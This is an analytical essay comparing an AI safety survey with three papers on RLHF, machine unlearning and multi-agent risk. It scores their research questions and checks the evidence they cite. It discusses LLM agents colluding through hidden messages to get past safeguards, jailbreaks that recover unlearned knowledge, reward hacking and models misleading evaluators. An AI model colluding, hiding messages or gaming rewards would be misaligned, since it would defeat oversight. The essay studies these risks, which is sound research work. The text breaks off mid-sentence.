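Evaluating reward models is hard because developers can usually judge a reward model only through the policy it trains. Casper and colleagues come close to posing a research question when they write that it is not clear which choices made while training the policy matter most for an accurate evaluation, such as the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computation and other settings. A student could vary each of these and measure, using human approval, which one most changes the evaluation of the same reward model. The problem passes four checks and lacks only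 a system. The appendix doesn't help, because it recommends "thorough and expensive evaluations" for a problem whose heading already includes the words "difficult and expensive".

**Efficiency and overfitting** concerns how often to stop training and collect new human judgements. The intervention is the length of the interval, and the natural comparison is between short and long intervals. Casper and colleagues suggest measuring how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model and how much a group of reward models disagree with one another. However, they point out that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring, so someone who found the right interval might not know it. The problem therefore does not meet the "answer" criterion.

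| Item | Passed on wording alone | Added by surrounding text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, question 77 | intervention, comparison | measure | 3 |
| Survey, question 78 | intervention, comparison, answer | measure | 4 |
| Survey, question 79 | intervention | measure, comparison | 3 |
| Survey, question 80 | intervention | measure, comparison | 3 |
| Survey, question 81 | intervention, answer | measure, comparison | 4 |
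| RLHF paper, partial observability | none | system, intervention, measure, comparison | 4 |
| RLHF paper, evaluating reward models | none | intervention, measure, comparison, answer | 4 |
| RLHF paper, efficiency and overfitting | none | intervention, measure, comparison | 3 |

These three problems make the RLHF paper look more specific than it is, since other entries in its list of 23 are less concrete. For example, it gives the same one-sentence remedy for unrepresentative evaluators and for evaluators with harmful opinions, which is to study and improve how developers select and train evaluators. The paper also raises some looser open questions outside the list. In Section 4.1, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear what type or combination of feedback works best for learning human goals, and how best to choose and train the people who give it. These questions would fit easily into the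 survey's numbered lists. The one about types of feedback would meet the criteria for intervention and comparison.

### Multi-agent risk

The survey's nine questions on multi-agent risk score between zero and three marks on wording alone. Question 61, the weakest, reads in full, "How can we train LLM-agents to avoid colluding behavior?" The discussion of collusion doesn't cover training, but the next part of the section mentions existing algorithms for training agents together, and the need to keep their messages in ordinary language and their work at an acceptable standard. These give a student an intervention and something to measure.

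Question 55, about how to test whether LLM-based systems cooperate, is the strongest on wording alone. Anwar and colleagues name three existing environments to build on. They also suggest adapting Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Melting Pot, a set of test worlds for groups of learning agents, for LLM agents. Both come with their own scoring, so a student has a system to study and a way to measure results, and a working adaptation would be an answer. The discussion adds a comparison of how agents behave under ordinary and adversarial conditions.

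Questions 57 and 58 tie for the highest total in the survey, five out of five. In question 57, Anwar and colleagues ask whether quality-diversity fine-tuning, which rewards a set of solutions for being both good and different from one another, makes LLM agents more robust to correlated failure. The question names a method that a reader can look up, and it has a yes-or-no answer. The discussion describes a system to study, agents that share a base model. It also mentions jailbreaks that work on several models, so a student could count how many agents fail under the same attack. Varying the agents' prompts takes fewer resources than the training and can be compared with it. A researcher would still have to pick the base model and the attack, but those are ordinary decisions.

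In question 58, Anwar and colleagues ask whether groups of LLM agents show abilities that a single agent lacks. The comparison is between a group and a single agent, and a task that only the group can do would answer the question. The discussion supplies a measure (performance on such a task), a simulated environment to work in, and a variable, since the result may depend on whether the agents are copies of one model or differ from each other. Question 58 therefore also scores five, but this score is less certain than the one for question 57 because nobody has specified a task, and a stricter reader would not give the mark for measure.

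Four questions come out in the middle:

- **Question 54**, on how pretraining, prompting and safety fine-tuning shape an agent's behaviour among other agents, fixes several interventions. The discussion adds environments and a list of traits to measure, such as altruism, spite and skill at negotiation.
- **Question 59** is a request for benchmarks of collusion that extend an experiment by Motwani and colleagues on hidden messages, so the system is that experiment's set-up. The discussion adds an intervention, which is to put agents under pressure to collude. It also adds a comparison, because agents in that experiment could collude even when their instructions forbade it.
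- **Question 60** includes the idea of "watchdog" agents that detect collusion among others. That is an intervention, and a watchdog that worked would be an answer. The discussion implies a measure, namely whether hidden messages still get through after steps such as paraphrasing.
- **Question 62** is about adapting mechanisms from multi-agent reinforcement learning, such as contracts and reputation. The discussion supplies the measure and the answer by reporting early evidence that some of these mechanisms increase cooperation and asking for a check on the others.

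Question 56 is about how agents that share a base model might use that fact to cooperate and raise social welfare. It gets two marks, one for the system (the shared model) and one for the measure (social welfare, which is standard in game theory). There is no suggestion of what to try, and the question's discussion adds no marks.

Hammond and colleagues present each research direction as a paragraph with a short title, and they say they aim for "relatively narrow proposals for future research" where possible. Three of the directions are about collusion. Under detection, they ask for general methods and suggest tools that read a system's goals from its inner workings. They describe real markets where pricing software seems to have colluded, including German petrol stations, and mention a measure of collusion from information theory that applies to any kind of model. Under mitigation, their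 call for "more general methods" has no content by itself, but they also list specific things to try, such as making sellers choose prices from a coarser grid, intervening while the agents learn, and rewording an agent's messages without changing their meaning. The chapter also has a case study with baseline rates for secret messages, from 16% to 26% depending on the model, which a new detector or countermeasure could try to reduce. The survey relies on the same experiment but doesn't give the rates.

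The third direction on collusion has no close counterpart in the survey's list. Hammond and colleagues ask which proposals for AI safety are most vulnerable to collusion. This wording meets the criteria for comparison and answer, since a ranking would settle the question. The paragraph also meets the criterion for systems, because it names candidates such as adversarial training and schemes where AI systems oversee one another. It meets the criterion for a measure too, which is whether agents together get past safeguards that hold for each of them alone. It gives little detail on how to make the agents collude. The direction scores four in total, the same as detection and mitigation, while the survey's three questions on collusion average 2.7, so the extra space did produce better tasks here.

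On correlated failure, the result is the reverse. Hammond and colleagues put their remedies into one sentence. The first, diversifying the models, is an intervention, and the chapter specifies the system to study as many agents running on a few similar models. But it gives no way to measure how correlated two agents are and doesn't suggest how much diversity would be enough. Compared with question 57, this is more policy advice than a research proposal.

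A nearby paragraph on simulation is more specific. Running a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, so Hammond and colleagues suggest fine-tuning smaller agents to stand in for them in a restricted domain. The suggestion includes a system, an intervention and a comparison with the larger agents, and it can be tested by checking whether the smaller agents are accurate stand-ins. It leaves out only which behaviours have to match. Judged by wording alone, it is the most specific item in the four documents, though it is an aside in a paragraph about something broader.

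| Item | Passed on wording alone | Added by surrounding text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, question 54 | intervention | system, measure | 3 |
| Survey, question 55 | system, measure, answer | comparison | 4 |
| Survey, question 56 | system, measure | none | 2 |
| Survey, question 57 | intervention, answer | system, measure, comparison | 5 |
| Survey, question 58 | comparison, answer | system, intervention, measure | 5 |
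| Survey, question 59 | system | intervention, comparison | 3 |
| Survey, question 60 | intervention, answer | measure | 3 |
| Survey, question 61 | none | intervention, measure | 2 |
| Survey, question 62 | intervention | measure, answer | 3 |
| Multi-agent report, detecting collusion | intervention | system, measure, comparison | 4 |
| Multi-agent report, mitigating collusion | none | system, intervention, measure, comparison | 4 |
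| Multi-agent report, collusion and safety methods | comparison, answer | system, measure | 4 |
| Multi-agent report, correlated failure | intervention | system | 2 |
| Multi-agent report, smaller agents as stand-ins | system, intervention, comparison, answer | none | 4 |

### Dissertation-sized questions

The averages for whole subjects are close.

| Subject | Survey, wording alone | Survey, with text | Dedicated paper, wording alone | Dedicated paper, with text |
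|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 (0.9 with the nine tasks) | 3.2 (1.6 with the nine tasks) |
| RLHF | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Multi-agent risk | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Where a group has only three items, one disputed mark moves its average by a third of a point, so most of the gaps in the two "with text" columns are not meaningful. The larger differences would remain under stricter or more generous marking: the low scores for the nine tasks on unlearning, the multi-agent report's lead on collusion, and the survey's lead on correlated failure. The scores also clearly depend on the surrounding text. None of the survey's 17 questions passes more than three checks on wording alone, but 15 pass at least three when read with the discussion. The numbered lists alone omit more than half of the useful detail.

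Fourteen of the 17 questions open with "can" or "how can". A student can answer such a question by building something, but failing to build it after three years does not show that the answer is no. Anwar and colleagues reduce this problem in places by adding a follow-up question that research could settle either way, such as whether quality-diversity fine-tuning is effective.

Low scores also partly follow from the survey's aim. Anwar and colleagues want each question to be about the size of a dissertation, and they describe the questions as "fairly open-ended". A question that passed all five checks on wording alone would describe a single experiment, like the invented one about pathogens. A dissertation needs several experiments and some room to change direction if the first one fails. Question 78 is about the right size, with one puzzle and three variables that could each fill a chapter.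 Others are too large or too small. Question 55 includes at least two projects, one on existing environments and one on adapting old benchmarks. Question 61 could occupy a whole research group or turn out to be a bad idea within a month, and a newcomer can't tell which from the wording.

The research questions most often omit the system to study. No survey question on unlearning or fine-tuning specifies a model, even when read with the surrounding discussion. A newcomer has to spend some time choosing one, but there is a good reason for the omission, because a question about GPT-4 becomes much less interesting once developers replace GPT-4. The case study in the multi-agent report has this problem. Its baseline rates are useful to a student, but they belong to particular models, so anyone using them today would first have to rerun the experiment on a current one.

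The dedicated papers mostly state problems rather than research questions, which is often a drawback for a student looking for a topic. The robotic hand is a better starting point than most of the survey's questions, but the student has to notice that a paragraph about a failure suggests a research project. Problem statements are more useful to engineers who already train models and want to recognise a failure when it happens. Casper and colleagues wrote partly for such engineers.

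Readers can also learn from problem statements which questions not to ask, but the survey's lists are poor at showing this. The RLHF paper's label "fundamental" is more helpful. Casper and colleagues apply it to the difficulty of judging superhuman work, on the grounds that human intelligence has limits. A student who hoped to solve that problem by training evaluators better would learn from the label to expect an improvement at most. They admit that the line between fundamental problems and others is soft and that several problems are close to it, so the label is a warning rather than proof that a problem can't be solved.

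Barez and colleagues similarly separate knowledge from capabilities, which question 82 covers together. They conclude that researchers should find specific uses for unlearning in data removal and look for other ways to control capabilities. Neither recommendation would score well on the five checks. But if Barez and colleagues are right, a student who took on the capabilities half of question 82 as written would be trying to use unlearning for something it is badly suited to.

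## What evidence each document cites for the same claim

Every research question assumes that something goes wrong, and the four documents cite evidence for these assumptions. A citation can come with a figure, a line about what the cited researchers did, or only a name. When there is only a name, readers know that evidence exists but have to find the cited paper to learn how strong it is. Three claims, one for each subject, appear in both the survey and a dedicated paper.

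| Claim | Document | Works cited | What the citations come with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned knowledge can return | Anwar and colleagues | 2 | names only |
| Unlearned knowledge can return | Barez and colleagues | 9 | names only |
| Human evaluators are unreliable | Anwar and colleagues | 19 | names, and one finding without a figure |
| Human evaluators are unreliable | Casper and colleagues | 9, plus the sources of some agreement rates | figures for agreement and for missed errors, and several short findings |
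| Simple pricing systems already collude | Anwar and colleagues | 5 | names only |
| Simple pricing systems already collude | Hammond and colleagues | 6 | short findings, and two figures from one study |

Many of the 19 works on evaluators are about remedies, because the survey's paragraph covers evaluators and remedies together. The nine works counted for the unlearning paper are the ones Barez and colleagues cite, in three places, as evidence that unlearned knowledge can return after further training.

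### Unlearned knowledge can return

Anwar and colleagues write that unlearning by further training "can fail to fully erase undesired knowledge", and they cite two papers. The first, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), examines one model, a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had replaced the names and special terms in text about the books with generic ones and trained the model on the result. They then asked GPT-4 to judge how well the model continued Harry Potter passages. On this score, which they called Familiarity, the unlearned model was 77% lower than the original.

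Lynch and colleagues suspected that the score flattered the method, because a high score requires the very words that the training taught the model to avoid. They ran eight tests, and the results varied a good deal:

- **Other languages.** The unlearned model still did worse than the original in Spanish and Russian, but the original did so badly there that the test reveals little.
- **Jailbreaks and added context.** Two jailbreak prompts raised the score modestly. Summaries of the story or the opening lines of the first book also raised it.
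- **Further training.** After training on 8,000 sentences from the books, the unlearned model came close to the score that the original had started with. It didn't catch up with a copy of the original that had the same extra training.
- **Trivia.** The gap shrank greatly on questions with two possible answers. On short-answer questions the unlearned model did better than the original.
- **Internal states.** On easy questions, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the unlearned model's internal activity as accurately as from the original's.
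- **A plain instruction.** Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its score, but not as far as unlearning did.
- **Side effects.** The unlearned model also lost familiarity with English mythology and with the making of the films.

The trivia result is the most damaging because it requires no attack. The instruction test favours unlearning, which conflicts somewhat with the survey's remark that a plain instruction remains a strong baseline, but the test relies on the score that Lynch and colleagues distrust. All five of the survey's requirements for an unlearning method have a counterpart among the eight tests, so Anwar and colleagues took more from Lynch and colleagues' paper than the citation suggests. Stephen Casper contributed to the survey, the unlearning paper and the paper by Lynch and colleagues.

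The second paper is mostly about something else. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, wanted to find out whether a given text had been among a model's training data. Their method rests on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely. They take the least likely 20% of the words (strictly, of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and average the logarithm of their probabilities:

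score(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here E is the number of tokens in that 20%, and the sum covers only those tokens. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method, so its result for any one passage is unreliable. In one of three case studies, Shi and colleagues used it to audit a model that was meant to have forgotten copyrighted books, and found that the model could still produce related content.

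This was Eldan and Russinovich's model again, so both of the survey's sources for the failure of unlearning concern the same model and the same series of novels. Eldan and Russinovich's paper is also among the three that Anwar and colleagues cite for the promise of unlearning. The survey's cautious wording is still justified, because a single failure shows that a method can fail. But this evidence wouldn't support a claim about how often unlearning fails, or about dangerous knowledge.

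Barez and colleagues write that models can quickly relearn hazardous material, and one of the three works they cite for this is the Harry Potter study. They cite further papers, by Hu and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, for the more worrying claim that training on harmless, unrelated data is enough to bring the material back. None of the three passages on the subject gives a number, so a reader can't tell whether a model regains a tenth of what it lost or nearly all of it.

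One of the nine works has a good answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start by separating information that is gone from information that is merely hard to reach. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

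I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. In other words, someone who could inspect every weight of the unlearned model would learn nothing about which year was right. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, which is why the two candidate years are adjacent.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and kept only the unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material the models were supposed to retain. In every case, further training brought back at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. The further training did not include the tested facts or anything they could be inferred from, so the model must have still had them after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that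 their 8,000 sentences had taught the model the books again.

The 88% is the unlearned model's test score divided by the original model's, with both scores taken after the same further training. Because the tests were multiple choice, this ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. For example, if the original gets 70% of four-option questions right and the unlearned model gets 61.6%, the ratio is 88%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered about 81% of what the original knew beyond guessing.

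Deeb and Roger also found that the result depends on how the model learned the facts. Researchers sometimes test unlearning on invented facts that they have just taught the model, because this gives them full control over what it knows. Such tests may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for safety. This warning is relevant to the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues call for, but they cite the paper without mentioning it. The survey was published before the experiment, so it could not have included the warning.

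### New harmful pathways after unlearning

The weakest support in the unlearning paper is in Section 4.7, on how safety measures interact. Barez and colleagues write that after developers unlearn a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect than the old ones. They cite no source. They say only that this "may" happen, but the same sentence treats it as a sign that knowledge in models is more entangled than researchers had understood. The introduction has a milder version, about a model making harmful substances from other materials, which also has no source of its own.

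In the next sentence of Section 4.7, Barez and colleagues state that models may develop compensatory behaviours that create new safety risks, and they do cite a source, a 2024 paper by Lo and colleagues. Elsewhere they cite the same paper for relearning. Lynch and colleagues, who tabulated the tests used in earlier papers, credit Lo and colleagues with testing whether a model forgets and whether further training undoes the forgetting, but not with testing side effects. The paper by Lo and colleagues is evidence that removed material comes back, and Barez and colleagues infer the new safety risks from that.

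The other experiments they cite don't fill the gap. Lynch and colleagues found that a model lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects, a side effect rather than a new ability. Deeb and Roger found that old facts returned. Their design also excludes the process that Barez and colleagues worry about most, in which a model rebuilds a dangerous ability from harmless parts. They chose facts that can't be derived from other facts, and they filtered a benchmark of hazardous knowledge partly because it included questions that tested skills. The 88% therefore supports the unlearning paper's sections on evaluation and relearning, but it isn't relevant to the argument about harmless parts in Section 4.3.

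That argument is plausible without an experiment, since a good mathematician can similarly forget a proof and find it again. But researchers could test it by removing a harmless piece of derived knowledge, such as a particular proof, confirming that it is gone with a test like Deeb and Roger's, and then seeing whether the model can derive it again without further training. If it can, they should then check whether its new route differs from the old one, as the claim about pathways requires.

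Section 4.7 also gives no citation for its claims that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make models resist later changes, that a safety mechanism for one domain may open vulnerabilities in another, and that combining safety techniques can compound the loss of performance. It does cite a source for the claim that fully automated unlearning systems "consistently struggle" with a series of trade-offs. In the abstract, Barez and colleagues call the tensions between unlearning and existing safety mechanisms "previously unexplored", which would explain the lack of sources. The section is therefore better read as a list of hypotheses, although its closing sentences refer to them as "observations" and draw lessons from them.

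The survey has no equivalent problem on this subject, mostly because two paragraphs leave little room for speculation.

### Human evaluators are unreliable

On evaluators, the survey's main source is the RLHF paper itself. Anwar and colleagues open their paragraph on crowdsourced evaluation by stating that good data is difficult and expensive to obtain, and refer readers to Section 3.1 of the paper by Casper and colleagues. They then name bias among annotators as a major challenge, and spend most of the remaining space on remedies, such as evaluation protocols that allow for known biases and proper incentives for workers. One proposed remedy is to replace the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that many developers use to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

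P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two answers. The formula allows for random slips, but not for an evaluator who is reliably wrong about one kind of answer.

The paragraph cites 19 sources and gives no figures. At least four of the 19 also appear in the RLHF paper's section on human feedback, so the two treatments differ less in what the researchers had read than in what they reported. Both groups cite Veselovsky and colleagues on crowd workers who use chatbots to do their tasks, and both describe this as common or increasingly common without saying how many workers do it.

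The survey and the RLHF paper also both cite a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues, but for nearly opposite purposes. In the survey, Anwar and colleagues cite it as a hopeful sign that language models could help people evaluate better. In the RLHF paper, Casper and colleagues cite it to show how poorly people evaluate without help, reporting that evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

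The RLHF paper's other figures are agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among evaluators and between evaluators and researchers. The paper cites them under a different problem, the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward model, and they are harder to interpret than the missed errors. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time, so 63% is closer to chance than to full agreement. But two careful people can also disagree because they want different things, without either making a mistake.

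A simple calculation shows what the range would mean if all disagreement did come from mistakes. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each evaluator finds it independently with probability p. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 63% then corresponds to evaluators who are right about 75% of the time, and 77% to evaluators who are right about 87% of the time. Real evaluators could be more accurate than this if some of their disagreements are matters of taste. They could also be less accurate, because the calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. Casper and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption, which is that evaluators who have to pick text that meets certain constraints tend to prefer evasive answers, so they agree with one another while making the same error. OpenAI also describes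 choosing evaluators for agreement with researchers' judgements when collecting its data, so a high agreement rate in such a group partly reflects how its members were selected.

The RLHF paper also gives figures on who the evaluators are. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from a pool that was 82% white. These evaluators differed from the general population, but the figures don't establish whether this caused any errors. Casper and colleagues also report that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though they say the exact cause is unclear.

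They are less careful with the heading "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well", which they label a fundamental problem. Besides the summary study, they cite one in which people missed security flaws introduced by coding assistants and another in which non-experts struggled to grade answers to hard questions. All three support the claim that people miss things even when the information is in front of them. But whether the problem is fundamental depends mainly on what will happen with superhuman models, which evidence from summaries and code can only suggest. A patient reader can in principle check a summary, so better tools might help people catch some of the errors they missed. Anwar and colleagues read the summary study this way.

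### Simple pricing systems already collude

Anwar and colleagues cover pricing in one sentence, citing five works for the claim that researchers have observed collusion between relatively simple AI systems both in the real world and in synthetic experiments. Hammond and colleagues cite the same five works and one more, and devote a case study to German petrol stations. The economists' study of those stations is the best-known real-world evidence that either document cites.

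Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had prices for every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018 but had to infer which stations used pricing software. According to trade publications, the software became widely available in 2017, so they searched each station's history for sudden shifts in how often it changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

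Comparing adopters with other stations would still have been misleading, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other effect on its profits. They chose the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted the software, because a brand's head office may subsidise or support it for all its stations.

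They then compared margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price. The pattern of results matters more than the average:

- A station with no competitor in its postcode saw no significant change in its margin after adopting.
- Stations with competitors gained about 0.9 cents per litre.
- In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one of them adopted.
- When both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%.

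If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped the lone stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. The timing also suggests this, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as expected if the programs needed time to learn. By then, stations were more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but their responses to price rises had not changed comparably.

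A quick response to price cuts is enough to keep prices high, even if competitors never talk to each other. In an invented example, two stations each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price and 5 a day during a price war, while a station that undercuts its rival earns 18. If the rival takes a week to react, undercutting gains 8 a day for seven days, or 56, and a five-day price war afterwards costs only 25. If the rival reacts within a day, undercutting gains 8 and the same price war still costs 25. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that faster detection shortens the period in which undercutting pays. German stations also have to publish their prices in real time, which gives the software perfect information about rivals.

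The figures in the multi-agent report are different. Hammond and colleagues write that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Those numbers match an earlier working paper from 2020, which is listed under Assad's name at Queen's University in Canada. The estimates changed as the economists revised their method:

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations in a small market adopted |
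|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier working paper, 2020 | not given in the abstract | 9%, only with competitors | 28%, two stations |
| December 2020 version | about 30% | about 9% | about 38%, two stations |
| Summary by Clark and Ershov, June 2023 | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40%, two or three stations |

By 2023, Assad, Clark and colleagues were using four signs that a station had adopted algorithmic pricing instead of three, including how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. It is reassuring that the main result held when the definition of an adopter changed. The final version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* about a year before the multi-agent report, which still cites the 2020 paper.

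The case study omits a condition, which matters more than its use of the old figure. The 28% reads as the effect of adoption in any market with two stations, but it applies only where both adopted. Where only one did, there was no effect, and that contrast is the main reason to suspect collusion.

The survey's word "observed" is too strong for another reason, which is that nobody saw the programs at work. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from prices, and then collusion from margins. They include a disclaimer that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in their study. Clark and Ershov add that nobody knows whether rival stations bought the same software. If they did, one supplier's program may have been setting both prices, an arrangement that competition lawyers call hub-and-spoke. That would also be bad for drivers, but it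 would not be a case of separate AI systems learning to cooperate, which both documents use the petrol case to illustrate.

The laboratory evidence is cleaner because researchers can see what the programs do. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing programs that used Q-learning competed repeatedly in the same market. Assad and colleagues report that the programs settled on prices and profits above the competitive level and punished any rival that undercut them. Klein found much the same in a similar set-up. Neither the survey nor the multi-agent report gives a figure for how far prices rose, although Hammond and colleagues state that these were independent learning algorithms in simple settings.

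A third source, by Brown and MacKay, doesn't fit the claim that both documents cite it to support. Anwar and colleagues list it among the synthetic experiments in which collusion appeared, and Hammond and colleagues cite it as theoretical evidence that pricing algorithms may learn to collude. According to Assad and colleagues, a 2020 version models firms that choose algorithms instead of prices, and shows that prices may rise even without collusion. This is an important alternative explanation, because high prices after firms adopt software would then not prove cooperation.

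Economists also had no consensus on whether, in theory, algorithms make collusion easier, as Assad and colleagues wrote in 2020 and Clark and Ershov in 2023. Better predictions of demand can make collusion possible where it wasn't before, but they can also help a firm identify when cheating on its rivals would be most profitable. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the petrol results "strongly suggest" collusion, and on the next page they describe most work on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings. The second judgement fits the evidence better, because the petrol study makes collusion the most likely explanation in one unusually transparent market, and its authors caution that the evidence is specific to that market.

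### Experiments and illustrations in the multi-agent report

The petrol stations are one of 13 case studies in the multi-agent report, and these differ a great deal in what they can prove.

- **New experiments.** Three are the report's own: the two driving models that block an ambulance, a study of how falsehoods and bias spread through networks of AI systems, and one of unprompted attacks on agents that oversee others. An appendix gives further details of each.
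- **Other groups' experiments.** Seven retell published work, including the hidden messages between language models, a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, and several simulations of conflict and cooperation.
- **Real events and systems.** Three describe the world outside the laboratory: the petrol stations, the "flash crash" of American share prices in 2010, and automated systems for nuclear retaliation.

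Some of the case studies came out of a 2023 hackathon, and it makes sense to read such small demonstrations as proof that a failure can happen. In the driving experiment, the two models learned their national rules from examples that GPT-4 generated and people then checked. Of the 40 runs, 31 ended in failure (77.5%), with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Models without special training failed 5% of the time, and the gap is far too large to be luck. More simulations would make the 77.5% figure more precise but no more relevant to real roads.

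The experiments cited from other papers are often larger. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight simulated nations, and all five models they tried escalated conflicts to some degree, even from a neutral start. Piatti and colleagues gave 15 models shared resources to manage, such as a lake full of fish, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Both results come with a number or a design that a reader can question, while the survey offers neither for its claims about groups of agents. But both experiments were simulations with rules written by the researchers, and the models had no lasting experience of the consequences.

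The historical cases are analogies rather than controlled comparisons. There is no untreated market to compare with the flash crash, and the trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than the agents the report is about. The nuclear case illustrates the danger of a threat that no human can call off. Hammond and colleagues say they wanted to ground each risk in real events, earlier research or new experiments wherever possible, and they label every case study by type in a summary table. A reader who skips the table could easily give a historical analogy the same weight as a controlled comparison, because both appear in identical boxes.

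## Which limits each document states

An experiment can show that a method failed, but not that every better version would. The four documents differ in how far their claims go beyond the experiments. Casper and colleagues say that no form of RLHF can fully solve ten of the problems they list. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot fully control what a capable model can do. Anwar and colleagues mostly report that current methods fall short, and leave open whether later ones will.

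These are limits of methods, but documents also have limits, such as omitted subjects and claims that may go out of date. Barez and colleagues discuss the limits of their method openly but say almost nothing about the limits of their paper. Anwar and colleagues do roughly the opposite.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues label 13 problems tractable and 10 fundamental in their headings. Developers can reduce even the fundamental problems, but they have to address what remains by adding other safety measures or avoiding RLHF.

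| Training step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

Casper and colleagues leave a word out of their definition of a fundamental problem. In Section 3 and Appendix B, they write that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", which is the opposite of what they mean. In their closing discussion, they give the intended meaning, that RLHF cannot fully solve these problems.

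A footnote gives careless mistakes by evaluators as an example of how soft the distinction is. The paper labels them tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even though nobody can eliminate them. Appendix B gives a short reason for every label and describes five of the 23 problems as marginal. Two of those five are labeled tractable, namely careless mistakes and the ease with which attackers exploit a trained policy. The reason given for the second concedes that certified protection against realistic attacks "has empirically been intractable", which fits poorly with the label.

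Casper and colleagues class the other three marginal problems as fundamental. One is the difficulty of expressing a person's values as a reward function, and the other two are reward models and policies that generalise badly. They write that better sampling can and should reduce the last two problems, but that a finite sample can never perfectly represent an endless range of situations. Careless mistakes are similar, since people can reduce them but not eliminate them. All three problems would be tractable by the footnote's standard and fundamental by the appendix's.

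Some of the reasons for calling a problem tractable are only hopes that methods will improve, while others include a proposed remedy. One example of the latter is mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs after RLHF. Less variety is sometimes good, since an assistant that is 90% sure of something should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. It is bad when people want a spread of outputs, such as a balance of genders. The proposed remedy for those cases is a form of reinforcement learning that aims for a chosen distribution, and researchers can test whether it works.

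Under this definition, solving a fundamental problem requires moving away from RLHF, but doing so may not be enough. In the next table, the reasons come from Appendix B, and the last column is a judgement about whether a different method would remove the problem.

| Fundamental problem | Reason in Appendix B | Would a different method remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks badly | Human intelligence is limited | Yes, if it doesn't rely on human judgement |
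| Models can mislead people | Human fallibility, especially under pressure from the policy | Yes, if nothing rewards approval |
| Good feedback is costly | Better examples take more effort | No, if it needs human data |
| Rich feedback is slow | Richer annotations take more effort | No, if it needs human data |
| One person's values don't fit a reward function | Context is too complex to model perfectly | Partly, if it has no reward function |
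| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | A limitation of AI alignment itself | No |
| Reward models generalise badly | Finite samples | Partly, since other learned parts can fail the same way |
| Policies exploit flaws in the reward (reward hacking) | Any imperfect reward model allows it | Yes, if nothing optimises a flawed score |
| Policies fail after deployment | Finite samples | No |
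| Optimal agents seek power | Power is useful for most goals | Partly, since other goal-driven systems may do it too |

Four of the ten "fundamental" problems would remain under nearly any other method. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the problem of a diverse society "trivial" and attribute it to alignment in general. They also recommend combining several safety measures that fail in different ways, but warn that such measures may be hard to find because many of the problems are not unique to RLHF. An engineer who switches methods because a problem is labeled "fundamental" will therefore sometimes still face it.

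### What a comparison leaves out

An example with two answers, A and B, illustrates the problem of rich and slow feedback. Evaluators always rate A 1. B is worth 10, but evaluators overlook its value in 60% of cases and rate it 0. B's ratings average 4, yet A wins 60% of comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry formula, written here with scores R instead of strengths, turns this into a gap between the scores:

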